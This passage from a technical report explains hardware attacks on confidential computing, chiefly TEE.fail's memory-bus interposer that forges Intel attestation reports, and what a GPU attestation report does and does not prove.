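The guest's half of the system depends entirely on the CPU. The CPU protects prompts and weights as they pass through main memory on the way to the GPU, and customers rely on its attestation to know that a guest is protected. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, disclosed in October 2025, that defeated both protections.

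TEE.fail exploits deterministic memory encryption in server CPUs, which produces the same ciphertext whenever a program writes the same value to the same address. An attacker who can observe the ciphertexts can learn which values they correspond to, then recognize those values later without knowing the key.

The researchers watched the data by placing a small circuit board, called an *interposer*, between a memory module and its socket. They built the equipment for less than $1,000, largely from second-hand parts. They also needed control of the host's kernel, which they modified to route the data they wanted through the monitored module at the right time. They then recorded the data while Intel's attestation software signed a report, and used the recording to work out the software's private key.

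With that key, they could sign false reports for any computer and make them appear to come from a genuine, fully updated Intel machine. They obtained a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, so they did not have to break the GPU's own attestation. Two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, passed NVIDIA's checks while running with no protection. The GPU's report was true, but because the CPU report was forged, nothing reliable linked that GPU to the guest that presented the report.

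The attacker needs physical access to one suitable machine, which can be their own rather than the one the customer intended to use. They could then try to attract customers to an unprotected machine that appears secure. This is a serious risk for networks that let anyone contribute a computer after passing attestation. The risk is smaller for a customer of a large cloud, where an attacker would need to install hardware in the data centre or redirect the customer's work elsewhere. But the cloud operator can install hardware, and confidential computing is supposed to guard against the operator.

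The vendors disagree about whether physical attacks are in scope. NVIDIA lists them among the threats that the H100's confidential mode addresses. Intel treats this type of attack as out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025), its response to the disclosure. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no fix. AMD's newest server processors were also vulnerable. A feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor did not prevent this, because the interposer reads the data directly from the memory bus.

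Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, appeared around the same time. WireTap, disclosed in September 2025, recovered an Intel signing key from a machine with older DDR4 memory in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Battering RAM used an interposer to make several addresses refer to the same place in memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the repeating encryption and notes that a fix requires new CPU hardware. For now, Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a secure location, or accepting only specific CPUs known to be in one.

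*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a more recent attack on AMD's EPYC Milan CPUs that uses only software and needs no interposer. The researchers first ran their own code on the CPU's security processor by exploiting a flaw in how it decrypts firmware. They then exploited weak access controls to read a secret stored in the chip, which the chip uses to derive the keys that sign its attestation reports. Judging by the title, an attacker with this secret could presumably make an insecure machine appear up to date. NVIDIA lists Milan among the CPU generations suitable for the H100's confidential mode, so some confidential GPU systems may be exposed to an attacker who has no physical access.

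### What a valid report proves

If the GPU's keys are still secret, a valid attestation report proves that NVIDIA made the chip, that it started with firmware NVIDIA approved, and that confidential mode is on. Altered firmware like that used against Arm's Mali GPUs would fail this check. The report does not prove which computer the GPU is in, so a customer also needs a trustworthy report from the CPU.

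Like a valid signature, the report does not prove that the firmware is free of flaws. A GPU running an approved version with an undiscovered flaw still passes attestation. Once NVIDIA knows about the flaw and releases a fix, customers can use attestation to identify GPUs that still run the old version and refuse to send them data.

Customers depend on NVIDIA at every stage of this check. The company writes the firmware, signs it, publishes the approved hashes and runs the service that reports revoked certificates.
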